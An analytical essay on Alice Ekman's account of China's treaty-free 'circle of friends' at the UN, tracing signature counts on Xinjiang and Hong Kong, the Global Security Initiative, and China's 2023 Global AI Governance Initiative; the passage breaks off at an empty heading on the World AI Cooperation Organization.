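# Alice Ekman on China's coalition-building and the contest over global technology governance

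## Ekman's central idea: a coalition without alliances

Alice Ekman is a French political scientist who studies the foreign policy of China and its neighbours. She writes often about how the Chinese government gathers support abroad. She argues that it is building a loose but growing coalition of states, many of them developing countries, that back its positions at the United Nations and may help it rewrite international norms, including those for digital technology. The members sign no alliance treaty with China and owe it no military help. Ekman thinks this looseness is deliberate and makes the coalition harder to oppose.

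Ekman has been Senior Analyst in charge of Asia at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU research agency, since September 2019, according to the institute's profile, *Alice Ekman*. Before that she headed research on China at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations in Paris. Ifri's *Alice Ekman* also mentions a post at the French embassy in China. She speaks fluent Mandarin, and part of what she reports about Chinese thinking comes from conversations in Beijing and Shanghai.

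Ekman developed the idea over several years. In a short EUISS alert, Ekman (2016) looked at the regional forums that China had set up with African states in 2000, Arab states in 2004, central and eastern European states in 2012, and Latin American and Caribbean states in 2015. Analysts usually studied these forums separately, but she proposed reading them together as one pattern of investment, forum-building and political messaging. She published an article on what she calls the "definition gap" in 2017 and, in August 2020, a brief on China and Russia with EUISS colleagues Sinikka Saari and Stanislav Secrieru. Ekman (2022) brought this work together in *China and the battle of coalitions*, her fullest statement of the idea. The paper appeared in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and eighteen months before China put forward its first global initiative on artificial intelligence.

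An EUISS paper gives its author's views and does not commit the EU. In July 2026, however, the EU itself accused China of trying to "reshape the global order" in a strategy paper, as Bermingham reported in *EU accuses China of seeking to reshape global order* (2026). This was some of the EU's strongest official criticism of Beijing, and it was close to what Ekman had written four years earlier. It only weakly confirms her argument, because EU officials and the analysts of an EU agency presumably read much the same material.

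Much of her evidence comes from the UN, where a government can publicly back another in three ways. It can sign a joint statement, which one delegation reads out in a debate on behalf of the signatories. It can co-sponsor a draft resolution before the vote. It can also vote by name if a member state requests a recorded vote, though many resolutions pass by consensus, with no record of individual votes. Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, so the support of many small states is valuable. Developing countries founded the Group of 77 in 1964 to use their numbers by negotiating together, and it now has more than 130 members. Ekman notes that China has always stayed close to the group, and that many, though not all, of the states that support Chinese positions belong to it. UN diplomats also use the term "group of friends" for an informal set of states that promotes one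 cause, but China's "circle of friends" is much wider.

### Friends without a treaty

"Circle of friends" (*pengyou quan*) is an official Chinese phrase for the states that support China's positions, and Ekman uses it to name the whole coalition-building project. "Friend" was a Soviet diplomatic term before Mao Zedong adopted it. The present policy dates from November 2014, when President Xi Jinping told a conference on foreign affairs that China should make more friends while keeping to the "principle of nonalignment". In July 2017 Yang Jiechi, one of China's most senior diplomats, wrote that the circle already covered the whole world. In June 2021 Xi still wanted to enlarge it, adding friends "who understand China".

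Yang and Ekman use the phrase differently. Yang's circle includes almost everyone with whom China has relations. Ekman's is narrower, and a state belongs to it to the extent that it supports Chinese initiatives and, above all, Chinese positions on sensitive issues in multilateral bodies. Chinese officials also rank China's friends. They call Pakistan, Cambodia and Serbia "iron-clad" friends, and Xi has called Russia China's best friend. But nobody publishes a list of members, and the size of the circle depends on which question is before the UN, so it is hard to measure whether the circle is growing.

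Chinese leaders object to the obligations of an alliance. An ally may have to send troops or money to a partner even when the two disagree politically, and Ekman concluded from interviews between 2016 and 2019 that the Chinese government finds such ties outdated and too constraining. China's 1950 alliance treaty with the Soviet Union lapsed around 1980. Its only alliance treaty still in force is the one it signed with North Korea in 1961, and the government does not officially present even that relationship as an alliance. A partnership, in the Chinese sense, does not oblige either side to defend the other from attack.

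China does expect diplomatic support on what it regards as its core interests. Ekman names four. One is Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have reportedly detained more than a million people unlawfully. Western governments want the UN to investigate these reports. Another is Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. The others are Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and the South China Sea, where Chinese claims overlap with those of several neighbours. China expects partners that do not support it on these issues at least not to oppose or criticise it.

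Staying silent is easy, and many governments can do it without feeling that they have joined anything. That includes allies of the United States, which Chinese diplomats also court. In November 2020 China signed a trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, with fourteen other Asia-Pacific countries, including Australia, which it was then punishing with trade sanctions for demanding an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In Ekman's reading, such cases suited Beijing because they made its network more ambiguous.

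Ekman argues that the same features make this approach hard to respond to. There is no treaty to refuse, no fixed concept to endorse and no rule that excludes American allies, so other governments struggle to take a clear and consistent position. A government that relies on Washington for its security might receive a loan for a port, a telephone network, a training course for its officials and, some months later, a joint statement to sign. Each offer arrives separately and has its own merits, and no one asks the government to change sides. A partner may also become more involved than it intended, for example by starting with Chinese telecommunications equipment and later buying technology with military uses. Washington, meanwhile, presses its allies to state their positions on Chinese infrastructure projects and 5G networks. Although Ekman does not put it in these words, the demand to choose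 will then seem to come from the American side to a government that dislikes choosing.

The coalition's looseness also has a drawback, which Ekman treats more briefly. A partner that has made no commitments can leave, or can support China on Hong Kong but not on trade. Ekman also thinks the ambition to replace the American alliance system in Asia is militarily unrealistic for now, given the strength of the US Navy.

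### From grievance to new norms

Ekman traces the method to Chinese leaders' belief that the present order is illegitimate. In her account, they think China for too long accepted a Western-shaped structure that gave it too few votes and too little say. They see NATO, the American-led military alliance, as a relic of that structure. Their hostility hardened in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Serbia and killed three Chinese nationals. The Chinese authorities have never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

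They also think this order is failing. Ekman found that well before the pandemic, policymakers and think-tank researchers in Beijing already took the irreversible decline of the West for granted, and the first Trump administration's withdrawals from international agreements seemed to prove them right. *Great changes unseen*, a 2025 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, describes the same belief but adds that Chinese leaders acknowledge the United States still dominates. They therefore have a reason to gather friends now, while their rival is weakening but still dangerous.

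Ekman points to fear as well as grievance. Chinese leaders see "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down several post-Soviet governments in the 2000s, as Western operations, and they worry that they could be next. Le Yucheng, then a vice foreign minister, told an interviewer in 2020 that false allegations had led to the destruction of Iraq and to air strikes on Syria, and that China would never let the same happen to it. Ekman calls Chinese claims of a Western plot in Hong Kong "highly questionable", but she takes the distrust behind them to be sincere and widespread among policymakers. The distrust is also selective, since Chinese diplomats who list American bombings have put the main blame for Russia's invasion of Ukraine on the West.

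Winning votes is not enough for a government with this fear. Votes may defeat one hostile resolution, but others will follow as long as most states accept that outsiders have a legitimate interest in how a government treats its own people. Chinese diplomats therefore try to change what states accept. They want regime change to be seen as illegitimate and other political systems to be recognized. In Ekman's account, Beijing sees this as a matter of political survival, so its search for diplomatic support becomes a contest over norms.

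Governments in this contest often use the same words but mean different things by them, which Ekman calls the definition gap. Her main example is "human rights." Western diplomats mostly use the phrase to mean what a state may not do to a person, such as jail a critic or ban a newspaper, while Chinese diplomats promote a definition that puts prosperity and economic development first. Critics of the detentions in Xinjiang and defenders of China's policy there could therefore both appeal to human rights as they understood them. Ekman reprints a joint statement defending the policy, which Belarus read out at the UN Human Rights Council in July 2020. The signatories affirmed their commitment to human rights and praised China for having "effectively safeguarded" those rights in Xinjiang, on the ground that there had been no terrorist attack for three years and that safety had returned.

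Many developing countries would put growth first even if China had never asked them to, so when they endorse such wording, they may be voting for a view they already held. A 1966 UN covenant protects economic and social rights, and the General Assembly adopted a declaration on the right to development in 1986, long before Xi took office. Ekman's account makes it hard to tell existing agreement from Chinese persuasion.

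### How much weight Russia can bear

Ekman calls the relationship between Beijing and Moscow the pillar of China's coalition-building. Both governments are authoritarian, consider NATO and the American alliance system illegitimate, and blame the West for colour revolutions. Her 2020 brief with Saari and Secrieru had already described a "normative partnership" between them, based on shared ideas about how states should behave. Ekman cites the brief for the two countries' growing coordination at the UN.

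Ekman's main evidence is the joint statement that Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on 4 February 2022, as the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing and twenty days before the invasion of Ukraine. The two sides declared a friendship with "no limits" and called their relationship superior to Cold War alliances. They explained at length a view of human rights that gives priority to economic rights, and they promised closer contact on the governance of artificial intelligence. Ekman infers from the document's length and structure that it took long planning and that the relationship is "extremely cohesive".

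The text does not quite support the idea that China and Russia share a view of the world. On the points that mattered most, each government said what the other wanted. Russia affirmed that Taiwan belongs to China, while China joined Russia in opposing NATO enlargement and expressed sympathy for Russian demands for security guarantees in Europe. Two governments with separate worries and a common opponent could have struck the same bargain.

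Ekman has kept to her position since. After Xi and Donald Trump met in late 2025, the EUISS reported that she had warned on French radio of a "dangerous coalition" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which increasingly traded in ways that evade sanctions. Around Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, according to an EUISS summary, she said that China believes it must surpass the United States and needs a "coalition dynamic, particularly with Russia" to do so. The EUISS also paraphrased a podcast interview in which she described a Chinese vision of the West as an adversary to overcome. These short remarks to broadcasters restate her thesis more than they add evidence for it. The one concrete detail is trade that evades sanctions, which one would also expect from countries that are merely useful to each other.

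The figures in ECFR's paper give considerable support to the rival reading, that convenience holds China and Russia together. In 2022 China accounted for 26% of Russia's trade and Russia for 3% of China's. By 2024 China was Russia's largest trading partner, while Russia ranked sixth for China. China gets discounted energy and a captive market, and the war in Ukraine keeps American attention away from Asia. Russia used to refuse to sell China its S-400 air-defence system and Su-35 fighters for fear that Chinese engineers would copy them, and agreed only when it was isolated after annexing Crimea in 2014. The friendship has also had limits in practice. China has supplied goods with civilian and military uses, but ECFR's analysts found that it had held back from lethal aid and from openly endorsing the war, because too close an association with Russia would put its standing and its European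 trade at risk.

Yet the same analysts do not expect the partnership to break. They call the 2022 statement a manifesto of a shared ambition to reshape the international order, count at least 113 joint military exercises up to June 2025, and predict that Chinese support will continue whether Russia wins or loses in Ukraine. They dismiss the hope that the West could separate Moscow from Beijing. Chinese commentators dislike this analysis. When EU foreign ministers wrote in July 2026 of a "shared ambition", Global Times' *EU’s ideology-driven ‘China challenge’ assessment reveals geopolitical anxiety* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who warned the EU against "subjective judgments". Global Times is part of the Communist Party's press, so the objection is little evidence about the relationship itself.

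The two readings differ on what could end the partnership. Ekman argues that the main thing that could hold back China's coalition would be new and acute differences between Beijing and Moscow. She thought this unlikely in 2022. The most likely cause, in her view, was a change of leader or regime in either capital, which might weaken the ideas the two governments share. ECFR's analysts think that Chinese support would extend to Putin's possible successors, since China needs a stable and dependent neighbour whoever governs it. If they are right, the partnership is more durable than Ekman supposed, though for reasons that have less to do with norms. It would then be safer to predict that Russia will side with China against the United States than that Moscow and Beijing will agree on what new international rules should contain.

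No such split had occurred by December 2026, so her argument stands by her own test. But the test covers only two countries. About fifty other governments have backed China at the UN, and whether they form a coalition in any useful sense depends on how China obtained their support.

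## How China gathers support at the United Nations

Ekman describes China's coalition-building as informal, fast-paced and multilayered. China prefers partnerships to treaties, has added partners much faster since 2014, and tries to win over port authorities and city governments as well as states and international organisations. Chinese diplomats were slow to learn how to build coalitions at the UN, where the results are easiest to count.

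The People's Republic took China's seat at the UN in 1971 and did little with it for two decades. As late as 2011, its delegation tried and failed to amend a resolution on minorities that Austria supported. China "was just really bad at it", Marc Limon, director of the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, told Ekman. Around 2012 and 2013, observers noticed that Chinese diplomats had begun attending meetings of every size, taking the floor and lobbying with more skill. For the first time, they promoted their own initiatives at the Human Rights Council, on subjects such as women's rights and health. When the United States and others resisted, they returned with more ambitious and better-prepared proposals. Ekman thinks they had fully absorbed the lobbying techniques of established democracies, and then combined them with blunt, ideological language that recalls the Mao era.

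### What China can offer

China does much of its persuading outside the UN's offices in New York and Geneva. The Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure programme that China launched in 2013, gives Chinese diplomats a standing reason to visit other governments. Countries join by signing a legally non-binding memorandum. According to Ekman, membership has since 2015 brought advantages such as easier access to senior Chinese officials, loans, technology and, during the pandemic, vaccines. More than 30 heads of state attended the Belt and Road Forum in 2019. They agreed only on a non-binding communiqué, but Chinese officials signed bilateral deals on the sidelines of such meetings.

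Technology creates longer-lasting ties than a single loan, since the buyer of a telephone network or a satellite service needs the supplier for years. Ekman expects the tie to be strongest where an authoritarian government uses Chinese surveillance and censorship tools to stay in power. China also trains foreign officials. In 2019 a ministry in Trinidad and Tobago advertised a Chinese government seminar on "China's Experience, China's Social System and Public Policy". Ekman concludes from that year's syllabus that Beijing offers its own system as a model.

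Some Belt and Road members sign statements supporting China, but membership alone predicts little about whether a government will sign. In July 2020, 53 governments backed the new security law in Hong Kong, and at least 43 of them had joined the initiative, according to Axios' *The 53 countries supporting China's crackdown on Hong Kong* (2020). Many of the African signatories were trying to renegotiate their debts to China at the time. But well over a hundred governments had joined the Belt and Road by then, and most of them did not sign.

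Chinese diplomats also use threats. Several diplomats told Human Rights Watch (2020) that China had warned delegations of economic and political consequences if they signed an October 2020 statement criticizing China.

### Posts, bridges and groups of friends

By 2020 Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, largely autonomous bodies that each deal with a single field. The four were the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Ekman attributes this to successful lobbying, and adds that China is good at placing its nationals in mid-level posts. In her view, China wants to change how the agencies work. At the ITU, China and Russia have pressed for reforms that would give governments more say over the internet.

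The United States tried to stop China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, from winning the 2019 FAO election. In a paper it circulated beforehand, which the development-aid news outlet Devex obtained, it named his defeat as the "primary objective" and accused the Chinese heads of the ITU and ICAO of favouring Chinese foreign policy. Qu won, but a year later China's nominee to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization lost to a Singaporean.

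China now leads one specialised agency, the FAO, where Qu Dongyu's term as head runs until July 2027. He was re-elected unopposed, with 168 of 182 votes, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese head of UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation re-elected*. A Colombian replaced the Chinese head of ICAO in 2021, and an American replaced the Chinese head of the ITU in January 2023. In April 2026 the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, listed Chinese nationals in senior international posts in *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026). It found a Chinese deputy at UNIDO and nobody from China in the ITU's General Secretariat.

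This weakens part of Ekman's account. She counted senior posts among the signs of China's growing influence, and by that measure its influence has declined, including in the agency that matters most for digital standards. Over the same years, more governments signed China's statements on human rights, so the coalition does not seem to depend on the posts. The difference may be because states elect agency heads by secret ballot, while Beijing can see who has signed a statement.

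Besides heading UN agencies, Chinese nationals have run the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs since 2007, as The Loop's *How China is reshaping UN development work* points out. Its current head, Li Junhua, previously directed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for international organisations, and another Chinese official directs the division that covers digital government.

It is harder to say what China gains from such posts. *The United Nations and China's Rise*, by the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, reports that Chinese nationals hold a disproportionate number of the leading FAO positions connected with Qu's priorities. Critics regard his Hand-in-Hand Initiative, which finds partners and money for poor regions, as support for the Belt and Road, and Welthungerhilfe thinks that projects in Panama, Laos and São Tomé and Príncipe serve Chinese interests. It is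 less sure how far any of this goes beyond bad practice elsewhere in the UN.

Ekman attaches more importance to what she calls "institutional bridging", in which China links existing institutions to one another and to those it has created, rather than building a wholly new order. Her best example is the Belt and Road. A majority of UN agencies have signed memoranda or letters of intent on it, which associate the UN with a programme that might otherwise look like a series of Chinese business deals. India opposes any mention of the Belt and Road in UN resolutions, so at least one large government thinks the association is worth preventing. But a letter of intent requires very little of an agency, and Ekman does not trace what the agencies did differently after signing. Her other example is a joint statement on food security by the FAO, the World Bank and two other bodies, which China promoted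 in April 2020. It is weaker evidence because four such organisations would quite likely have issued a statement in a pandemic anyway.

China has also helped to set up several informal "groups of friends" at the UN. The Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations began in 2021 with 17 member states and Palestine, an observer state. Its members include Russia, Iran, Syria, Cuba and North Korea, which makes it look like a group of sanctioned states. Under its founding note, ambassadors meet at least every three months, and members take turns as coordinator and draft joint statements. The Group of Friends on the safety of UN peacekeepers, which China launched in April 2021, had much broader appeal. Chinese media counted 49 countries and regional organisations in it, including Brazil, Indonesia and Rwanda. A group for China's Global Development Initiative followed in January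 2022, and China has since used the same format for AI. Ekman thought it too early to tell whether the groups had changed any votes.

China often lets another state take the lead. In March 2021 Belarus spoke for 70 countries at the Human Rights Council in defence of China's policy in Hong Kong. That June the General Assembly considered a resolution calling for a halt to arms flows to Myanmar, where the army had seized power. Belarus asked for a recorded vote and then cast the only vote against. China abstained with 35 others, and 119 states voted in favour. Ekman takes this as a case of China staying in the background. The Hong Kong statement fits that reading well, but Belarus was itself under Western sanctions in 2021 and had its own reasons to oppose such a resolution.

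According to Ekman, Beijing controls its diplomats so closely that they use the same template in one institution after another. For example, they have proposed a development bank in both BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body. China has also founded one in Beijing. The repetition makes Chinese diplomats predictable, and Ekman advises European governments to study their behaviour in one body to anticipate it in the next.

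### Counting the Xinjiang signatures

On 22 June 2021 Canada read a statement to the Human Rights Council on behalf of more than 40 states, asking China to let the UN's human rights chief into Xinjiang immediately. China's supporters answered the same day that Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet were China's internal affairs. Ekman gives their number as 65 in her text but shows 69 on her map. She does not explain the difference, but the lower figure comes from a Global Times article published that day, and the map uses data from the Chinese foreign ministry. Governments can add their names to a joint statement after it is read out, so the map is probably based on a later list.

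Chinese media used a different method to reach "more than 90". They took the 65 signatories and added over 20 countries that planned to speak separately in China's favour. The total therefore included speeches that had not yet been given, and Ekman found it hard to confirm. Three months earlier, the foreign ministry had counted support on Hong Kong the same way, adding "another 20-plus countries" to the 70 that Belarus spoke for.

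In October 2020 China's ambassador claimed the support of nearly 70 countries. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 had signed a statement on Xinjiang and 54 had signed one on Hong Kong. That makes 99 signatures, so at least about 30 governments must have signed both. The others defended China on one of its core interests but did not sign the statement on the other.

Independent counts contain mistakes too. Dui Hua (2021), an American foundation that works on behalf of prisoners in China, gives 53 signatories for the Xinjiang statement of July 2020 and 46 for the one on Hong Kong. The list Ekman reprints has 46 names for Xinjiang, and Axios counted 53 for Hong Kong, so Dui Hua seems to have swapped the two figures.

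The Swiss think tank foraus (2024) calls this contest a "race to signatures", which China's side regularly wins. Beijing presses its diplomats to deliver results, and Ekman reports that their methods sometimes backfire. Some delegates found them pushy or intimidating. Others thought China was no longer a developing country and had grown as condescending as the other great powers. In June 2019 China and Russia blocked an attempt in the Security Council to condemn the killing of civilians in Sudan, which displeased many African governments. Some states also found their names on published lists of China's supporters without having agreed to it, which Ekman calls "diplomatic cheating". If this happened often, the counts would be much weaker evidence of support, but her only source is an interview with Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, and she gives no names or numbers. She adds that governments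 annoyed by such treatment rarely turn against China and mostly try to stay neutral.

### Why governments sign

Ekman has better evidence of which countries support China than of how China wins their support. Anyone can check the lists of signatories, but her account of the private lobbying relies on a handful of experts, chiefly Limon, Jones and Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group. They know the UN well, but none of them can speak for a government that signed. The lists don't show why a government signed either. A foreign ministry might sign because Chinese arguments convinced it, because it needed a loan, or because it did not much care about Xinjiang and saw no reason to offend Beijing.

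A statistical undergraduate thesis on Xinjiang, written by Plengpanit at the University of California, San Diego, helps to separate these motives. Plengpanit found that Chinese investment and trade win very little open support, and arms sales win only a moderate amount. Their main effect is to keep governments silent. A country's own commitment to human rights influenced its position at least as much, and more consistently. The thesis should carry limited weight because it is undergraduate work, but its findings are consistent with Ekman's remark that China expects its partners at least not to criticise it.

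The working paper *Shifting political influence* examines debt and voting in the General Assembly from 1990 to 2020. It compares each country with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all countries in a given year. Countries that owed a lot to China moved away from its positions when they defaulted. Ekman worried about the opposite, that a debtor such as Sri Lanka would remain China's partner against its will. Apparently a government aligns itself with China while it expects more money, and has less reason to do so once it must seek a rescue elsewhere. It is also uncertain whether lending changes a country's positions or follows from them, because China has lent more, and on better terms, to countries whose foreign policy was already further from Washington's.

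A vote commits a government more than a signature does. In October 2022, after the UN's human rights office found possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, Western states asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the matter, not to condemn anyone. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Swissinfo reported intense Chinese lobbying behind the scenes. Most African members voted no, though Somalia voted yes. China's mission warned that "any other developing countries could be targeted anytime in the future". That argument works on a government that fears scrutiny itself, even without a Chinese loan.

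Democracies and NATO members were more likely to vote for the debate, while buyers of Chinese arms were more likely to vote against it. But China sells more arms to undemocratic governments, so the arms trade may partly reflect an existing similarity between regimes. China won because eleven countries abstained, three of which could have reversed the result by voting for the debate. Plengpanit thinks China can use its economic tools to secure this kind of help.

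Later that month 50 states signed a critical statement in New York, the largest group to have done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *Record Number of States Condemn China's Persecution of Uyghurs* (2022). Cuba replied on behalf of 66 states, according to China Daily (2022). The number of critics has since fallen. Free Tibet's *15 countries raise Tibet at the United Nations General Assembly* counted 15 in October 2024, and The Free Press Journal's *15 Nations Condemn China For 'Systematic' Human Rights Abuses At UN Assembly* (2025) gives the same number for November 2025. In early December 2026 there were 13, according to Newsroom America's *Thirteen Nations Condemn Worsening China Human Rights Abuses at UN* (2026). China's mission said that 88 countries had joined China in a rival statement, according to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. accusations on human rights* (2026).

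| Date and place | Critics | China and its supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, Geneva | 25 | 50 | Dui Hua |
| October 2019, New York | 23 | 54 | Dui Hua |
| October 2020, New York | 39 | 45 | Dui Hua |
| June 2021, Geneva | more than 40 | 65 or 69 | Ekman |
| June 2022, Geneva | 47 | nearly 70 | Global Times |
| October 2022, New York | 50 | 66 | Human Rights Watch; China Daily |
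| December 2026, New York | 13 | 89 | Newsroom America; Xinhua |

China's side rose from 66 countries to 89 in the last row, which supports Ekman's prediction that the circle would grow. The collapse on the critics' side has more to do with the West than with China. Germany signed in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026, and France signed in neither of those last two years. The EU criticised China sharply in 2026, so these governments are unlikely to have adopted Beijing's view of Xinjiang. More likely, the critics can no longer agree on a common text. The supporters' text of 2026 was also easy to sign because, besides calling Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet internal affairs, it endorsed multilateralism and each people's right to choose its own path of development.

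Far fewer governments support a more demanding text. In October 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called on Western countries to lift all their unilateral sanctions immediately and unconditionally, and objected to tariffs. He spoke for 28 countries including China, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). The *Joint Statement on Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that he also spoke for 28 a year earlier, including Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and North Korea. Twenty-eight is not far above the 20 or so "hardcore" supporters Ekman counted in 2022, and less than a third of the number that defended China on human rights two months later.

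## Labels first, content later: from the Global Security Initiative to AI

Some Chinese initiatives require almost nothing of other governments at first, which makes them easy to sign. Ekman examined one of them, the Global Security Initiative (GSI), in a March 2023 EUISS brief, *When the process matters more than the content*. She argues that Chinese leaders care less about what such an initiative contains than about the activity it sets off. China's circle of friends grows as other governments endorse the name, attend the conferences and send officials to the training courses.

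Xi first spoke of the GSI in April 2022 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan. According to Ekman, foreign diplomats had to guess what it meant, and their Chinese counterparts had to mention it despite having only a vague idea of it. A concept paper followed ten months later. It listed twenty priorities for cooperation, from terrorism and drug trafficking to climate change and AI, in such broad terms that Ekman found it hard to see the paper as a constructive step on any of them. Xi had launched the Belt and Road the same way, and its first action plan appeared a year and a half later.

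She was more interested in the last and shortest part of the paper, on "platforms and mechanisms", because it showed what China would do next:

- Chinese diplomats would campaign for the GSI and try to put its name into as many joint statements as possible, including statements with the EU.
- They would revive forums that China already ran, such as the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and create new ones.
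- They would start GSI activities at the UN, probably including a group of friends.
- They would promote the GSI in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, BRICS and every other body where China has a say.
- China would offer money, partly from funds that already existed.
- It would train more foreign soldiers and police. The paper promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

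Some of the GSI's content predated it. China already had data security initiatives with the Arab League and with Central Asian states, and its diplomats now presented them as part of the GSI. Ekman calls this "rebranding".

Ekman thinks it would be a mistake to underestimate the GSI, because governments were endorsing it despite its vagueness. Russia did so in September 2022, and around a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also said they would work with China on it. Ekman calls these six a majority of the organisation's members, although Azerbaijan, Belarus and Iran were not full members at the time. Chinese sources claimed that more than 80 countries and international organisations supported the GSI. Ekman found this hard to corroborate because the supporters had signed no document.

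She also sees two serious aims behind the campaign, neither of which depends on a precise document. China wants a security order that the West does not lead, with non-interference in internal affairs as its most important norm, so that subjects such as Xinjiang and Taiwan disappear from the agenda. It also wants to extend the model it already offers developing countries to cover domestic security.

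The thesis is hard to refute in this general form, because any later content can be taken as proof that the process is working, and a lack of it as proof that content never mattered. But Ekman also made checkable forecasts. She expected China to use the third Belt and Road Forum, planned for later in 2023, to link the Belt and Road with its newer initiatives. When Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at that forum in October, China Daily reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson had described it as part of China's effort to advance its initiatives on development, security and civilisation. Ekman was right, but the forecast was fairly safe because Chinese officials mention Xi's initiatives at most large events.

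Other analysts have noticed the same habit. JISS, an Israeli think tank, observed that China starts with a general statement and gradually adds detail. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel noted that analysts call the GSI a "campaign" because its content changes as ideas settle and support grows. By the GSI's fourth anniversary, Romaniuk's *Security Without Institutions* (2026) called it Beijing's most explicit attempt to reshape the foundations of international security governance.

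The GSI is the second of four general initiatives that Xi has proposed: the Global Development Initiative (September 2021), the GSI (April 2022), the Global Civilisation Initiative (March 2023) and the Global Governance Initiative (September 2025). According to Fravel, the government officially placed the first three under an older slogan, the "community of shared future", in autumn 2023. When the government presented a white paper on global governance in June 2026, state media also reported on preparations for a new AI organisation, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows.

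Ekman wrote her brief seven months before the AI initiative and mentioned AI only in the list of security challenges. Since then she has written on the EU's dialogue with China (December 2023), Chinese and Russian military exercises (2024, with Ondrej Ditrych) and China's turn towards the "Global South" (July 2025), according to the EUISS publication list, *China*. None of these titles or summaries mentions AI. Applying her thesis to China's AI diplomacy is therefore an inference from what she wrote about security.

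### The text of October 2023

China published a text for the AI initiative within days of announcing it, while the GSI's concept paper took ten months. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is short, with eleven proposals of one paragraph each.

One proposal is that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. Many governments would like protection from foreign companies that ignore their laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This position extends to AI the norm of non-interference that Ekman identified as central to the GSI, and a government could use it against a foreign chatbot that gives unwelcome answers about the country's politics.

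Another proposal would give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It calls for open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures". In *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, written in autumn 2023 when he was a doctoral student at Oxford, Huang connects these objections with American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Developing countries may like the proposal for a different reason, since most want access to AI systems but few can build their own.

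The ministry proposes a system for testing AI and assessing its risk, with different rules for each risk level. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict. It also says AI should always remain under human control, and people should be able to review, monitor and trace it. Other paragraphs cover privacy, discrimination, misuse by terrorists and caution in military applications. But the ministry does not specify who would run the tests, which systems count as high-risk or what would happen to a developer whose system failed.

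In the last proposal, China asks for a greater voice for developing countries and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. This commits China to very little. Huang points out that developing countries have far more influence at the UN than in Western-led forums such as the G7, so the choice of venue helps both them and China.

The text also illustrates Ekman's definition gap. It lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", but its English version does not contain the phrase "human rights", and the equal rights it proclaims belong to countries. Huang notes that a Chinese position paper on AI ethics, submitted in Geneva in November 2022, had still discussed human rights and basic freedoms. The later text does give individuals some protection, for example against biased systems and the theft of their data.

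### Filling the label

Chinese officials began promoting the initiative at once. On 23 October, five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador had it circulated at the UN (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The letter lists several items on the UN's agenda, including sustainable development, cybercrime and even the treaty banning biological weapons. In early November Gao Lin, an official of China's internet regulator, explained how to put the initiative into practice, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Gao wanted it to guide technical standards, form a key part of international exchanges, and feature at major events and on "various platforms and occasions". This resembles the campaign Ekman had described for the GSI.

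China was still promoting the initiative two years after its release. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), submitted to a UN commission on science and technology that November, opens with the initiative's text. *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, a web page from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, credits the initiative with providing "Chinese perspectives and wisdom", a stock phrase of Chinese officials. In this case, what Ekman calls institutional bridging consists of a sentence of praise on a website.

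China also set up a group of friends for AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. China and Zambia chair the group, and eighty countries and UN entities belong to it, according to Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation welcomed the group in a joint statement, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list two Chinese action plans, one on capacity-building in 2024 and one on governance in 2025. A Shanghai conference in July 2026 produced two more, one on development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

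China's AI diplomacy has so far followed a sequence similar to the GSI's, but China has now given it a treaty and an organisation. This makes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the best available test of whether content follows the label.

### What WAICO has become

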